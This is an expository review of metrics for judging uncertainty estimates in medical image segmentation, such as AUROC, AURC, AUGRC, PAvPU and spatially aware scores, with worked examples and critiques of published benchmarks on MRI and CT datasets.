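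Pretraining on a huge image collection doesn't guarantee good calibration either. The SAM2-based network of Landgraf and colleagues was badly calibrated on indoor photographs with plain softmax. *BALD-SAM* (2026), which compares strategies for prompting the Segment Anything Model, reports ECE over all pixels but uses it only to rank the strategies, acknowledging that confident background dominates the number. Even ranking by whole-image ECE is risky, because the result can depend on which pixels are included. In the prostate scans of Mehrtash and colleagues, replacing a single cross-entropy network with an ensemble lowered the ECE around the gland from 8.08% to 4.12% but raised it over the whole scan from 2.15% to 2.62%.

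## Testing whether uncertainty falls where the errors are

Even a well-calibrated model's uncertainty estimates may not help locate its errors. In radiotherapy, a clinician checks the outlines of organs before treatment, and an uncertainty map that is bright only where an outline is wrong would save time. *Improving Uncertainty-Error Correspondence in Deep Bayesian Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes a training loss meant to produce such maps for head-and-neck CT and prostate MRI. An evaluator tests a map for this purpose by treating it as a detector of wrong pixels.

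### Scoring the map as a detector

The evaluator picks a threshold and flags every pixel whose uncertainty lies above it. Comparing the flags with the actual errors gives three rates:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{wrong and flagged}}{\text{all wrong}}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{right and flagged}}{\text{all right}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{wrong and flagged}}{\text{all flagged}}$$

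Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, of which 100 are misclassified, and the threshold flags 90 of the misclassified pixels and 495 of the correct ones. Recall is high (0.90) and the false positive rate is low (0.05), but precision is only 90/585 = 0.15, so about six in seven flagged pixels are correctly classified.

Moving the threshold from high to low traces two curves. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the area under it is the AUROC, which has a simple meaning:

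$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{right}})$$

Here $u_{\text{wrong}}$ and $u_{\text{right}}$ are the uncertainties of a randomly chosen wrong pixel and a randomly chosen right one. *Knowing what you know in brain segmentation using Bayesian deep neural networks* (2018) used this analysis on brain MRI and found that a modified form of dropout had a higher AUROC than ordinary dropout, both at the training site and elsewhere.

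The AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve. A random uncertainty map has an AUROC of 0.5 for any model, but its AUC-PR equals the model's error rate, which is 0.01 in the example. An AUC-PR of 0.30 is therefore thirty times the chance level for a model with a 1% error rate, but barely above chance for one with a 25% error rate, so papers should report the error rate next to the AUC-PR.

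AUROC and AUC-PR also respond differently to easy background. Suppose a 10,000-pixel image has 100 wrong pixels, all in a border strip of 1,000 pixels. The map gives every pixel in the strip higher uncertainty than any pixel outside it, but its values within the strip are random. On average, a wrong pixel then outranks all 9,000 pixels outside the strip and half of the 900 right pixels inside it, so the AUROC is (9,000 + 450)/9,900 = 0.95. The score is high even though the map can't tell right from wrong pixels within the strip, where all the errors are. Cropping away 8,000 of the outside pixels lowers the AUROC to (1,000 + 450)/1,900 = 0.76, with the same model and the same errors. The AUC-PR is about 0.10 before and after the crop, because none of the removed pixels ranked above a wrong one.

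In *A Quantitative Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Maps Applied to Multi-Class Segmentation* (2021), Camarasa, Bos and colleagues used AUC-PR to compare uncertainty measures. They trained 144 versions of a 3D U-Net to segment the carotid artery in MRI, varying the number of training images, the dropout rate and the type of dropout. Predictive entropy and mutual information performed best on the 52 test patients, with no clear difference between them. Predictive entropy outperformed the class-averaged variance of the dropout outputs in an estimated 63% to 78% of models. Such a comparison is fair because all the maps for a given network are scored against the same set of wrong voxels.

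### High AUROC with a poor segmentation

When the maps come from different models, the sets of wrong voxels differ too, and AUROC takes no account of how large they are. The results on ACDC, a public collection of heart MRI scans, that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SegWithU*, report are a striking example. SegWithU is a small add-on that learns, from labelled scans, to produce uncertainty maps for a network whose own weights stay fixed. These are five of the nine methods in the comparison:

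| Method | Dice | AUROC | Area under risk-coverage curve (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time augmentation | 0.6607 | 0.9826 | 8.15 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.9061 | 0.9813 | 2.53 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.9010 | 0.9549 | 6.31 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.9035 | 0.9714 | 4.68 |
| SegWithU | 0.9035 | 0.9838 | 2.49 |

The last column gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate among accepted voxels as the system accepts more of them, so lower is better. Test-time augmentation and the ensemble do not differ significantly in AUROC, although test-time augmentation has a Dice score 25 points lower. Its area under the risk-coverage curve is three times as large, because that measure depends on the number of errors as well as their ranking.

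The heart Dice score of 0.66 with test-time augmentation needs checking, because the same network without augmentation, shown in the temperature-scaling row, reaches 0.90. Averaging the network's outputs over all eight combinations of flips lowered the Dice score by 24 points on hearts but only one or two on brain tumours and livers. The paper doesn't explain the drop. It is possibly because the network has to tell the left ventricle from the right, and a mirror image swaps them. If so, a better choice of flips would avoid most of the drop, and the table is weak evidence against test-time augmentation in general.

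The AUROC comparison shows a blind spot only if Fu and colleagues scored each method on the errors in its own segmentation. Their formula is written for the fixed network and leaves this unclear, but their results suggest that they did. If they had scored test-time augmentation and temperature scaling on the same wrong voxels, test-time augmentation should have had a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve, given its higher AUROC, but its area was 1.7 times as large as temperature scaling's.

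Test-time augmentation makes many more errors yet still detects them well, probably because the same process causes the errors and raises the uncertainty. Where the flipped copies give conflicting labels, averaging produces both wrong labels and high entropy, which makes the extra errors easy to find. Someone choosing between test-time augmentation and the ensemble by AUROC alone would choose test-time augmentation even though it makes the segmentation worse, so any table of AUROCs needs to include segmentation quality.

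Fu and colleagues also show that either calibration or ranking can worsen while the other stays nearly the same. SegWithU produces one map for adjusting the probabilities and another for ranking the voxels. When they trained it for calibration only, the Brier score was 0.0114, close to the full version's 0.0113, but the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.71. Training for ranking only kept the AUROC at 0.98 but worsened the Brier score to 0.0122.

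### Removing the most uncertain pixels first

A sparsification curve takes the number of errors into account. The evaluator removes the most uncertain pixels step by step and records the error rate among those that remain. If 1,000 pixels contain 20 errors, and the 65 most uncertain pixels include 15 of them, removing those 65 leaves 5 errors among 935 pixels, or about 0.5%. Removing 65 pixels at random would leave the error rate at about 2%. With a perfect uncertainty map, all 20 errors would be among the 65 pixels removed.

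The usual summary is the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE), which *Segmentation Re-thinking Uncertainty Estimation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) lists among the standard metrics. It measures the gap between the actual curve and the perfect one:

$$\text{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \bigl[r(f) - r^{*}(f)\bigr]\,df$$

Here $r(f)$ is the error rate after removing the fraction $f$ of pixels with the highest uncertainty, and $r^{*}(f)$ is the error rate after removing the same fraction, wrong pixels first. AUSE still depends on accuracy even though it subtracts the perfect curve. If errors are rare and mostly near the top of the ranking, AUSE is roughly the error rate times (1 − AUROC). Two models with an AUROC of 0.98 and error rates of 1% and 3% would have AUSEs of about 0.0002 and 0.0006. This dependence is reasonable when choosing which system to use, but misleading when comparing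 how well uncertainty maps rank errors.

AUROC, AUC-PR and AUSE depend only on how the pixels rank by uncertainty, so doubling every uncertainty value doesn't change them. Some filtering metrics also depend on the values themselves, such as the one used in the BraTS brain tumour challenge. It removes all voxels above a given uncertainty, rewards a high Dice score on the rest, penalises the removal of correct voxels and averages the results over thresholds. Camarasa and colleagues applied a slightly modified version to their artery maps, and for all three classes the uncertainty measures that ranked first and last by AUC-PR swapped places. The measure with the best BraTS score had the lowest uncertainties overall, so fewer correct voxels exceeded the thresholds. A paper that reports only one of these metrics could have reached the opposite conclusion with the other.

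### Accuracy and uncertainty by patch

Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, moved the test from pixels to small square patches. A patch counts as accurate if the share of correct pixels in it exceeds one threshold, and as uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeds another. That puts each patch into one of four groups, with counts $n_{ac}$ (accurate and certain), $n_{au}$ (accurate and uncertain), $n_{ic}$ (inaccurate and certain) and $n_{iu}$ (inaccurate and uncertain). Patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty (PAvPU) is the share of patches in the two desirable groups:

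$$\text{PAvPU} = \frac{n_{ac} + n_{iu}}{n_{ac} + n_{au} + n_{ic} + n_{iu}}$$

This is the ordinary accuracy of the error detector, and it has the same weakness as pixel accuracy for small nodules. Take 1,000 patches, of which 20 are inaccurate, and compare a map that calls everything certain with one that flags 15 of the inaccurate patches and 50 accurate ones:

| | All certain | Useful map |
|---|---|---|
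| Accurate, certain | 980 | 930 |
| Accurate, uncertain | 0 | 50 |
| Inaccurate, certain | 20 | 5 |
| Inaccurate, uncertain | 0 | 15 |
| PAvPU | 0.980 | 0.945 |
| Share of inaccurate patches flagged | 0 | 0.75 |
| Share of certain patches that are accurate | 0.980 | 0.995 |

The useless map gets the higher PAvPU because flagging an inaccurate patch adds one to the numerator and flagging an accurate patch subtracts one. Flags therefore raise the score only if more than half of the flagged patches are inaccurate. PAvPU weights missed errors and false alarms equally, although for a driver or a surgeon a missed error can be far worse.

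The metrics in the two bottom rows of the table, which Mukhoti and Gal define separately, avoid the problem when read together. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation using Operators in the RKHS* (Singh and Principe, 2022) reports both metrics and PAvPU for road scenes, averaged over a range of uncertainty thresholds. With one of the paper's networks on the CamVid dataset, an ensemble flagged 69% of the inaccurate patches and Monte Carlo dropout only 26%. Their PAvPU scores were nearly the same, at 0.81 for the ensemble and 0.79 for dropout.

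The scores also depend on the settings. According to *Probabilistic Deep Learning for Instance Segmentation* (2020), Mukhoti and Gal used patches of 2 × 2 pixels and an accuracy threshold of one half, but other studies can use different values. Singh and Principe space their uncertainty thresholds evenly between the smallest and largest values in a set of images. A single extreme pixel can therefore shift every threshold, and squaring all the uncertainties changes the average score without changing their ranking.

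### Scattered noise and bright outlines

Patch metrics begin to account for position, which pixel metrics leave out. Suppose an uncertainty map flags 15 wrong pixels and 50 correct ones. The 50 false alarms could be scattered across the scan or form a thin band beside the faulty edge. AUROC would be the same in both cases because it uses only each pixel's uncertainty and whether the pixel is wrong, but a radiologist would find the band much easier to work with. AUROC also gives no credit for a near miss, such as a line of high uncertainty two pixels away from the error.

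Real maps differ in this way. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a paper on blood vessel segmentation, reports that dropout marks large regions as somewhat uncertain, while test-time augmentation tends to produce high disagreement at boundaries and thin structures.

*Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty*, by Zeevi, Lieffrig and colleagues, proposes three metrics that take voxel position into account. Below, $u(x)$ is the uncertainty at voxel $x$, and $\epsilon(x)$ is 1 if the label there is wrong and 0 if it is right.

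Boundary uncertainty concentration (BUC) compares the mean uncertainty in a strip $R$ around the predicted boundary with the mean uncertainty everywhere else:

$$\text{BUC} = \frac{\bar u_{R}}{\bar u_{R} + \bar u_{\text{outside }R}}$$

A uniform map has a BUC of 0.5. If the mean uncertainty is 0.3 in the strip and 0.1 outside it, BUC is 0.75.

Boundary-aware ECE (BA-ECE) sorts voxels into bands by their distance from the reference boundary and compares the mean uncertainty in each band with the error rate there:

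$$\text{BA-ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\bigl|\bar u_{i} - \bar\epsilon_{i}\bigr|$$

The weight $w_i$ is inversely proportional to the average distance of band $i$ from the boundary, so mismatches near the edge count most.

The spatially-aware calibration error (SPACE) blurs the uncertainty map $U$ and the error map $E$ with the same Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$ and averages the absolute difference:

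$$\text{SPACE} = \text{mean}\,\bigl|\,G_\sigma * U - G_\sigma * E\,\bigr|$$

The blurring gives credit for uncertainty that falls near an error, and its width $\sigma$ determines how near it has to be. Lower values of SPACE and BA-ECE are better, while a higher BUC means that uncertainty is more concentrated at the edge.

Like PAvPU, SPACE can score an all-zero map, which calls everything certain, better than a useful one. Without blurring, and with uncertainties of only 0 and 1, SPACE is the share of voxels where the flag and the error disagree. If the 1,000 patches above were single voxels, the all-zero map would score 0.020 and the useful map 0.055. Replacing the ones and zeros with the true error rates of the flagged and unflagged voxels, 0.23 and 0.005, improves the useful map's score only to 0.033. Blurring lowers that score further because neighbouring hits and false alarms average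 out, while the all-zero map's score stays at about 0.020. Whether a good map beats an all-zero one therefore depends on $\sigma$, so a study that uses SPACE should also report the all-zero map's score.

### An experiment with the answer fixed in advance

To test their metrics, Zeevi and colleagues took prostate MRI scans and a pretrained nnU-Net, and made two uncertainty maps per case, each from 30 dropout passes. A high, fixed dropout rate produced a diffuse map, which they called low quality. An adaptive dropout rate produced a map concentrated on boundaries, which they called high quality. The error map was the same for both and came from the network without dropout. They then counted how often each metric gave the better score to the high-quality map:

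| Metric | Share of cases | Cases, if there were 48 |
|---|---|---|
| SPACE | 95.8% | 46 |
| BUC | 91.7% | 44 |
| BA-ECE | 89.6% | 43 |
| ECE | 83.3% | 40 |
| AUC-PR | 75.0% | 36 |
| AUROC | 72.9% | 35 |
| PAvPU, patch size 5 | 68.8% | 33 |
| PAvPU, patch size 11 | 33.3% | 16 |

The paper reports 36 cases, but 95.8% of 36 is 34.5, which isn't a whole number of cases. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases if the total is 48, but the paper doesn't explain the other twelve. It also doesn't say whether the pretrained network was trained on these scans. If it was, it would make unusually few errors on them.

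The bigger problem is that the comparison is circular. Zeevi and colleagues chose the better map by its appearance, and a metric that increases with uncertainty near boundaries will be higher for the map with more of it there. BUC is the extreme case because it doesn't use the errors, except perhaps to set the width of the strip. If a model outlines one tumour well, misses another completely and is uncertain only along the outline it drew, BUC is a perfect 1.

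The AUC-PR results show how this affects the ranking of the metrics. On average, AUC-PR was 18% higher for the boundary-focused map, which suggests that this map was usually the better error detector. In a quarter of the cases, though, AUC-PR was no higher for the boundary-focused map than for the diffuse one. The diffuse map may have been as good or better at finding the errors in those cases, but the experiment counts each of them as a failure of AUC-PR.

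SPACE and BA-ECE compare uncertainty with errors, so their results are more informative than BUC's. But both also compare the size of the values, and a high dropout rate may simply make the uncertainties too large everywhere. Ordinary ECE doesn't use position, yet it selected the intended map in 83% of cases, which fits this explanation. PAvPU's result reversed, from 69% to 33%, when only the patch size changed. This is the least disputable finding because it holds whichever map was better. Showing that the spatial metrics measure quality would require a measure that doesn't depend on how the map looks, such as the time a radiologist takes to correct the segmentation using each map.

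### Does the map beat a ruler?

Errors in a decent segmentation cluster at the edges of objects, and so does uncertainty. Some of the agreement between them may be due to nothing more than that. The simplest control is to throw the uncertainty map away and score each pixel by

$$s(x) = -d(x),$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance from pixel $x$ to the nearest boundary in the predicted mask. This needs no probabilities, ensemble or dropout, just the finished segmentation. The evaluator computes AUROC and AUC-PR for $s$ as for any other map. An uncertainty method that doesn't beat these numbers has found out nothing about the errors beyond where the edges are. The distance score has an obvious limit, because it can't point to an object that the model missed entirely and that lies far from any predicted boundary. Those are also the errors a radiologist would most want flagged, so they are where an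 uncertainty map has the most to offer.

This control is easy to run but surprisingly hard to find in the literature. *Principle-Guided Supervision for Interpretable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close, reporting the rank correlation between uncertainty and distance to the nearest class boundary for six methods. On CT scans of the whole heart, the correlations for dropout, test-time augmentation and an ensemble ranged from −0.47 to −0.54, so uncertainty tended to fall with distance, but the relationship was only moderate. On the ACDC heart scans, the same three methods had correlations between −0.01 and 0.12.

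However, Sui and colleagues treat a strong negative correlation as desirable, even though its calculation doesn't use errors. The distance score itself would have a perfect correlation of −1. Their method had the strongest correlation on ACDC, at −0.77, but they had trained it to make uncertainty fall with distance.

Another way to control for distance is to hold it fixed and test whether uncertainty still separates right pixels from wrong ones. Saumya B (2025) did something close to this for brain tumours in *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation*, using a public set of 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients and holding out a fifth of the slices for testing. Saumya B trained a U-Net four times, once without augmentation and once each with flips, rotations and scaling. Uncertainty was the variance of each pixel's output over 50 dropout passes, and error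 was 1 for a wrong pixel and 0 for a right one. Over whole images, the Pearson correlation between the two was 0.30 to 0.38 and the Spearman (rank) correlation was 0.11 to 0.12. On the predicted tumour boundary, both were between −0.01 and 0.05.

Saumya B concludes that dropout variance is a poor guide to errors both overall and at the boundary. The boundary result supports this, but the whole-image result is much better than it looks. With rare errors, even a perfect ranking has a low rank correlation. If a share $e$ of the pixels is wrong and no two uncertainties are equal, then

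$$\rho = (2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{3e(1-e)}$$

Tumours covered about 1.7% of the pixels in the training masks, and the network without augmentation had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.78. These figures imply that it misclassified roughly 0.6% of pixels, which limits the rank correlation to about 0.13. The observed correlation of 0.11 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92, well above the 0.5 expected by chance, although this is a rough estimate because the study averaged correlations over images.

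Errors are much more common on the boundary, so the same formula allows much higher correlations there. If between a tenth and a half of the boundary pixels were wrong, the observed values correspond to AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.55. The map therefore separated correct pixels from wrong ones very well over the whole image but hardly at all along the boundary. The border-strip example shows the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.95 that came entirely from locating the strip. A plain distance score might have done about as well on these tumours, though the study didn't test one.

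Saumya B limits the finding to this kind of network, data and uncertainty measure, and suggests that predictive entropy or mutual information might do better. The artery results of Camarasa and colleagues partly support this over whole images. Entropy may not help much at the boundary, because the predicted edge is where the average probability crosses one half. Where the image is blurred, entropy along that edge is close to its maximum whether the label is right or wrong.

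One can also evaluate uncertainty maps with the border regions excluded, as Reitani (2026) did in a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano. The thesis proposed measures that suppress "trivial boundary uncertainty", one of which increased relative recall by more than 40% in the test without borders, compared with the standard region. This kind of test can show whether a map finds missed objects and false ones. An AUROC over the whole image can obscure this because it includes thousands of easy pixels.

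## Testing whether a model can tell which images it got wrong

An uncertainty map can show a radiologist where the errors in a scan's segmentation probably are, but only once someone has opened the scan. A hospital that segments thousands of scans can't inspect every one, so it has to choose which to check. This choice usually concerns whole images. If software calculates a tumour's volume from its outline, a large error anywhere in the outline makes the volume wrong, and so would deleting the doubtful pixels. Kahl and colleagues doubt that deferring single pixels has a plausible use. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, argue similarly that people measuring volumes or planning radiotherapy have to either keep a segmentation or reject it.

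Segmentations can also be judged in parts. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which covers 127 classes in CT and MRI, judges each anatomical structure separately, so one bad outline doesn't have to mean rejecting the whole scan. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) objects that a score for the whole image doesn't specify how much of the image a reviewer should see, or what share of the errors would remain unseen. But one score per image is enough to decide whether to keep or reject it. What follows assumes that each image already has such a score, from an uncertainty map or another source.

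### Accepting images one at a time

The evaluator first gives each test image a risk, usually $r = 1 - \text{Dice}$. They then sort the images from least to most uncertain and accept them one by one. Coverage is the share of images accepted so far, and selective risk is the average risk of those images. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the selective risk over all coverage levels:

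$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{(i)}, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

Here $r_{(i)}$ is the risk of the image with the $i$-th lowest uncertainty, and $n$ is the number of images. Take four images with Dice scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.35, so their risks are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.65. The table compares a perfect ordering with one that puts the worst image first and sorts the other three correctly:

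| Images accepted | Coverage | Selective risk, perfect ordering | Selective risk, worst image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.050 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.075 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.117 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| AURC | | 0.123 | 0.379 |

If a hospital reviews the most uncertain quarter of its scans and accepts the rest, the accepted scans have an average Dice score of 0.88 under the perfect ordering and 0.73 under the other. Random uncertainty scores have an expected AURC equal to the average risk, which is 0.25 here, so a single badly misplaced image makes the second ordering worse than chance.

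Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering, which leaves 0 and 0.256. Both measures also work with other definitions of risk. For example, Smith and Ferrie replace Dice with mIoU for semantic segmentation and with panoptic quality, the usual score for panoptic segmentation.

### The dispute over AURC

AURC improves when the uncertainty score sorts the images better, but also when the model segments them better. A model with Dice scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 has an AURC of about 0.03 even if its uncertainty sorts the images exactly backwards.

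Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues argued for AURC in image classification in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2023), and Zenk and colleagues extended the argument to segmentation. Both groups want a measure that covers the whole system, because a change meant to improve uncertainty estimates, such as adding dropout layers, can make the segmentation worse. Combining segmentation quality and uncertainty quality in one number is less helpful for comparing uncertainty scores.

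Excess AURC is meant to remove the effect of segmentation quality, but it can give a poor model a perfect score. If a model has a Dice score of 0.40 on every image, every ordering is equally good, so its excess AURC is 0. The excellent model with the backwards ordering scores worse, at 0.015.

Like AUSE for pixels, excess AURC depends on how large the errors are. Halving all four risks in the table while keeping their order halves the excess AURC from 0.256 to 0.128. Zenk and colleagues also report a normalised version, which divides the excess AURC by the excess AURC of random scores, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is chance. The ordering with the worst image first has a normalised score of 2.0 both before and after the halving.

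Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to AURC itself. Selective risk divides by the number of accepted images, which is right for a patient whose scan has already passed the check. But averaging it over all coverage levels gives heavy weight to the few images ranked safest, because they count at every level, even when very few images are accepted. Among 100 images, a complete failure (risk 1) adds 0.052 to the AURC if it ranks as the safest image, 0.042 if second and 0.007 if fiftieth.

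Their alternative, generalized risk, divides the accepted error by the number of all images:

$$G_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{(i)}, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} G_k$$

The same failure now adds 0.0100, 0.0099 or 0.0051, so its weight falls steadily the later it comes in the ordering. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) measures the total error in accepted images divided by the number of all images received, averaged over possible thresholds. For the four images, it is 0.097 with the perfect ordering and 0.197 with the worst image first.

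The choice can change which of two systems scores better. For example, suppose systems A and B each segment ten images, and every segmentation is either fine or a complete failure. A fails on two images, which rank as the safest and the least safe. B fails on three, which rank fourth, fifth and sixth.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 | 3 |
| AUROC for failures | 0.50 | 0.43 |
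| AURC | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.18 |

System B fails more often than system A and ranks its failures worse, yet it has the better AURC. A's single confident failure accounts for nearly all of the difference.

Traub and colleagues found such reversals in real data too. They compared 13 confidence scores on six image classification datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, AURC placed the entropy of dropout outputs above a learned score that had a more accurate classifier and a better confidence ranking. Only a few of the learned score's 446 failures caused this, and they involved ambiguous or mislabelled photographs. This is a reason to worry about medical images, where the reference segmentation is often debatable too. But the experiments covered only classification,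 so they don't show how often the choice of metric changes a ranking of segmentation methods.

AURC's emphasis on confident failures has some merit, because a failure that the system rates as its safest case is unlikely to be caught. Zenk and colleagues, whose team includes Traub, considered a related curve on which such failures have little effect, but kept AURC because it was established. Reporting both areas takes almost no extra computation, because they use the same sorted list. If a hospital knows that it can review 10% of its scans, the selective risk at 90% coverage is more useful than either area.

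Segmentation research has no standard measure. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) reports AURC alongside AUROC and average precision, while *Better than Average* (2026) uses excess AURC.

### Rank correlation and Dice cut-offs

Many papers use Spearman's rank correlation between the uncertainty score and the Dice score, which doesn't account for how much worse one segmentation is than another. Zenk and colleagues give an example of four images with risks of 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72. Swapping either the two best or the two worst images in a perfect ordering lowers the strength of the correlation from 1 to 0.8. But swapping the two best ranks a poor segmentation as the safest, while swapping the two worst hardly matters because their risks are nearly equal. AURC rises from 0.335 to 0.435 with the first swap and only to 0.336 with the second. AUGRC rises by 0.025 with the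 first and 0.001 with the second.

Another common method is to call every segmentation below some Dice score a failure and compute the AUROC for detecting failures. This makes sense if the application has a natural limit, but the limits vary a great deal:

- *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) uses a Dice score below 0.50.
- *IMPACT-Seg* uses 0.7, with 0.5 as a second analysis.
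- *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) uses 0.82, and also counts a segmentation as failed if the 95th percentile of the distances between its boundary and the reference boundary exceeds 2.5 mm.

Different organs may well need different limits, but changing the limit can greatly change the result even when the segmentations and their order stay the same. In the ordering with the worst image first, a limit of 0.5 makes that image the only failure, and the AUROC is 0. With a limit of 0.82, the image with a Dice score of 0.80 also fails, and because it ranks as the least safe, the AUROC rises to 0.5.

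The measures also disagree in practice. *Measuring Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) compares three scores on the ClinicDB dataset. The score with the best AURC (0.798, against 0.821 and 0.835) had the worst AUROC for detecting failures (0.348, against 0.477 and 0.437). The AURC differences are small relative to the variation over three training runs, and none of the scores detected failures better than chance. An AURC near 0.8 also means that the accepted segmentations were very poor, so this example is useful mainly as a warning about the metrics.

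If a network misses a structure entirely, *IMPACT-Seg* has no predicted region from which to compute a score, so it leaves the structure out of the AUROC and lists it separately as an undetectable failure. Without that count, a model could improve its AUROC by missing difficult structures entirely.

### A benchmark on six datasets

Zenk and colleagues tested a wide range of methods under the same conditions. Five of their six datasets include test images that differ systematically from the training images:

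| Dataset | Training cases | Test images | Shift in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, 2D MRI slices | 939 | 1,565 | Artificial image corruptions |
| Brain tumour, 3D MRI | 235 | 100 | More low-grade tumours |
| Heart MRI | 190 | 450 | Other scanner manufacturers |
| Prostate MRI | 26 | 92 | Other hospitals |
| Covid lung CT | 160 | 109 | Other hospitals |
| Kidney tumour CT | 367 | 122 | None |

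The study trained 25 U-Nets per dataset, using five random seeds for each of five splits of the training data, and compared single networks, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of five networks.

The winner was a very simple score that Roy and colleagues had proposed in 2019. Each of the $M$ ensemble members or dropout passes produces its own mask, and the score is the average Dice between all pairs of masks:

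$$\text{pairwise Dice} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{a<b} \text{Dice}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b)$$

An ensemble of five members gives ten pairs of segmentations to compare. Low overlap within the pairs means that the members disagree about the outline, so the scan should go to a reviewer. The calculation doesn't need a reference segmentation or an uncertainty map. It also measures disagreement relative to the object's size, whereas the average entropy over the whole image tends to be higher for large objects simply because they have longer boundaries.

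These are the AURC values for the main methods, averaged over the five divisions:

| Method | Brain 2D | Brain 3D | Heart | Prostate | Covid | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, mean entropy | 0.151 | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.273 | 0.365 | 0.161 |
| Single network, Mahalanobis distance | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.337 | 0.285 | 0.151 |
| Single network, predicted Dice | 0.097 | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.319 | 0.305 | 0.098 |
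| Dropout, pairwise Dice | 0.081 | 0.113 | 0.128 | 0.248 | 0.251 | 0.089 |
| Ensemble, mean entropy | 0.089 | 0.166 | 0.138 | 0.234 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| Ensemble, pairwise Dice | 0.076 | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.084 |

Pairwise Dice between ensemble members has the lowest AURC on every dataset. Its AURC is lower than that of a single network with mean entropy by 0.125 for Covid and 0.077 for kidney tumours. The paper's text gives both differences as above 0.1, which doesn't match its table for kidney tumours. A difference of 0.125 means the average Dice score of the accepted scans is 0.125 higher, averaged over all coverage levels.

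Part of this comes from the ensemble's better segmentations. Replacing mean entropy with pairwise Dice for the same ensemble isolates the effect of the score. This lowers the AURC from 0.166 to 0.105 for 3D brain tumours and from 0.143 to 0.084 for kidneys, but on the prostate scans the two AURCs are nearly equal, at 0.234 and 0.230.

AURC and Spearman correlation also gave different rankings of dropout and ensembles. By Spearman correlation, pairwise Dice worked slightly better with dropout than with an ensemble on kidneys (0.77 against 0.75, ignoring the sign) and prostates (0.84 against 0.81). By AURC, it worked better with the ensemble on both.

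Zenk and colleagues repeated the comparison with normalised surface distance, a score based on how closely two boundaries match, and the ranking of methods stayed much the same. This suggests that pairwise Dice did not win just because the benchmark defined risk by Dice. Earlier work on ensembles with pairwise Dice had produced mixed results, and one research group had found dropout better on similar brain scans, but the benchmark's six datasets are stronger evidence than one or two. Dropout also did well in the benchmark, so a hospital can get most of the benefit without training five networks.

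Pairwise Dice misses errors that the ensemble members share. In one kidney scan, they agreed on masses outside the kidneys and on an extra kidney that didn't exist, so the failure would have gone unnoticed. On some Covid scans, pairwise Dice was also far from the true Dice score, so a clinic can use it to sort scans but shouldn't use it to predict the true score.

### An unfamiliar scan need not be a badly segmented one

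The Mahalanobis distance in the table measures how unusual an image is. The evaluator runs the training images through the segmentation network and records the features $e$ in its narrowest layer. With their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the score for a new image is

$$s = (e-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu)$$

so a deviation counts for more in directions where the training images vary little. When Zenk and colleagues tested how well each method separates shifted scans from familiar ones, this distance came first on most of the datasets that allowed the comparison. As a detector of failures it was mediocre, and on the prostate scans it did worse than the mean entropy of a single network.

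An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a test set has 100 scans from a familiar hospital, 5 of them badly segmented, and 100 from a new hospital, 15 of them badly segmented. A score that separates the two hospitals perfectly but is random within each has an AUROC of 1 for detecting the shift. Its AUROC for detecting failures is only 0.64, because 85 of the 100 scans it flags are fine and it misses the 5 failures from the familiar hospital. The kidney dataset is an extreme case, with many failures but no deliberate shift. The rank correlation between Mahalanobis distance and segmentation quality on that dataset was only 0.03.

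Shift detection can still be useful, since a strong shift can cause failures. On the Covid scans, the distance had a much better AURC than mean entropy (0.285 against 0.365 for a single network), and it sometimes came first when surface distance defined the risk. But a test still has to measure the failures themselves.

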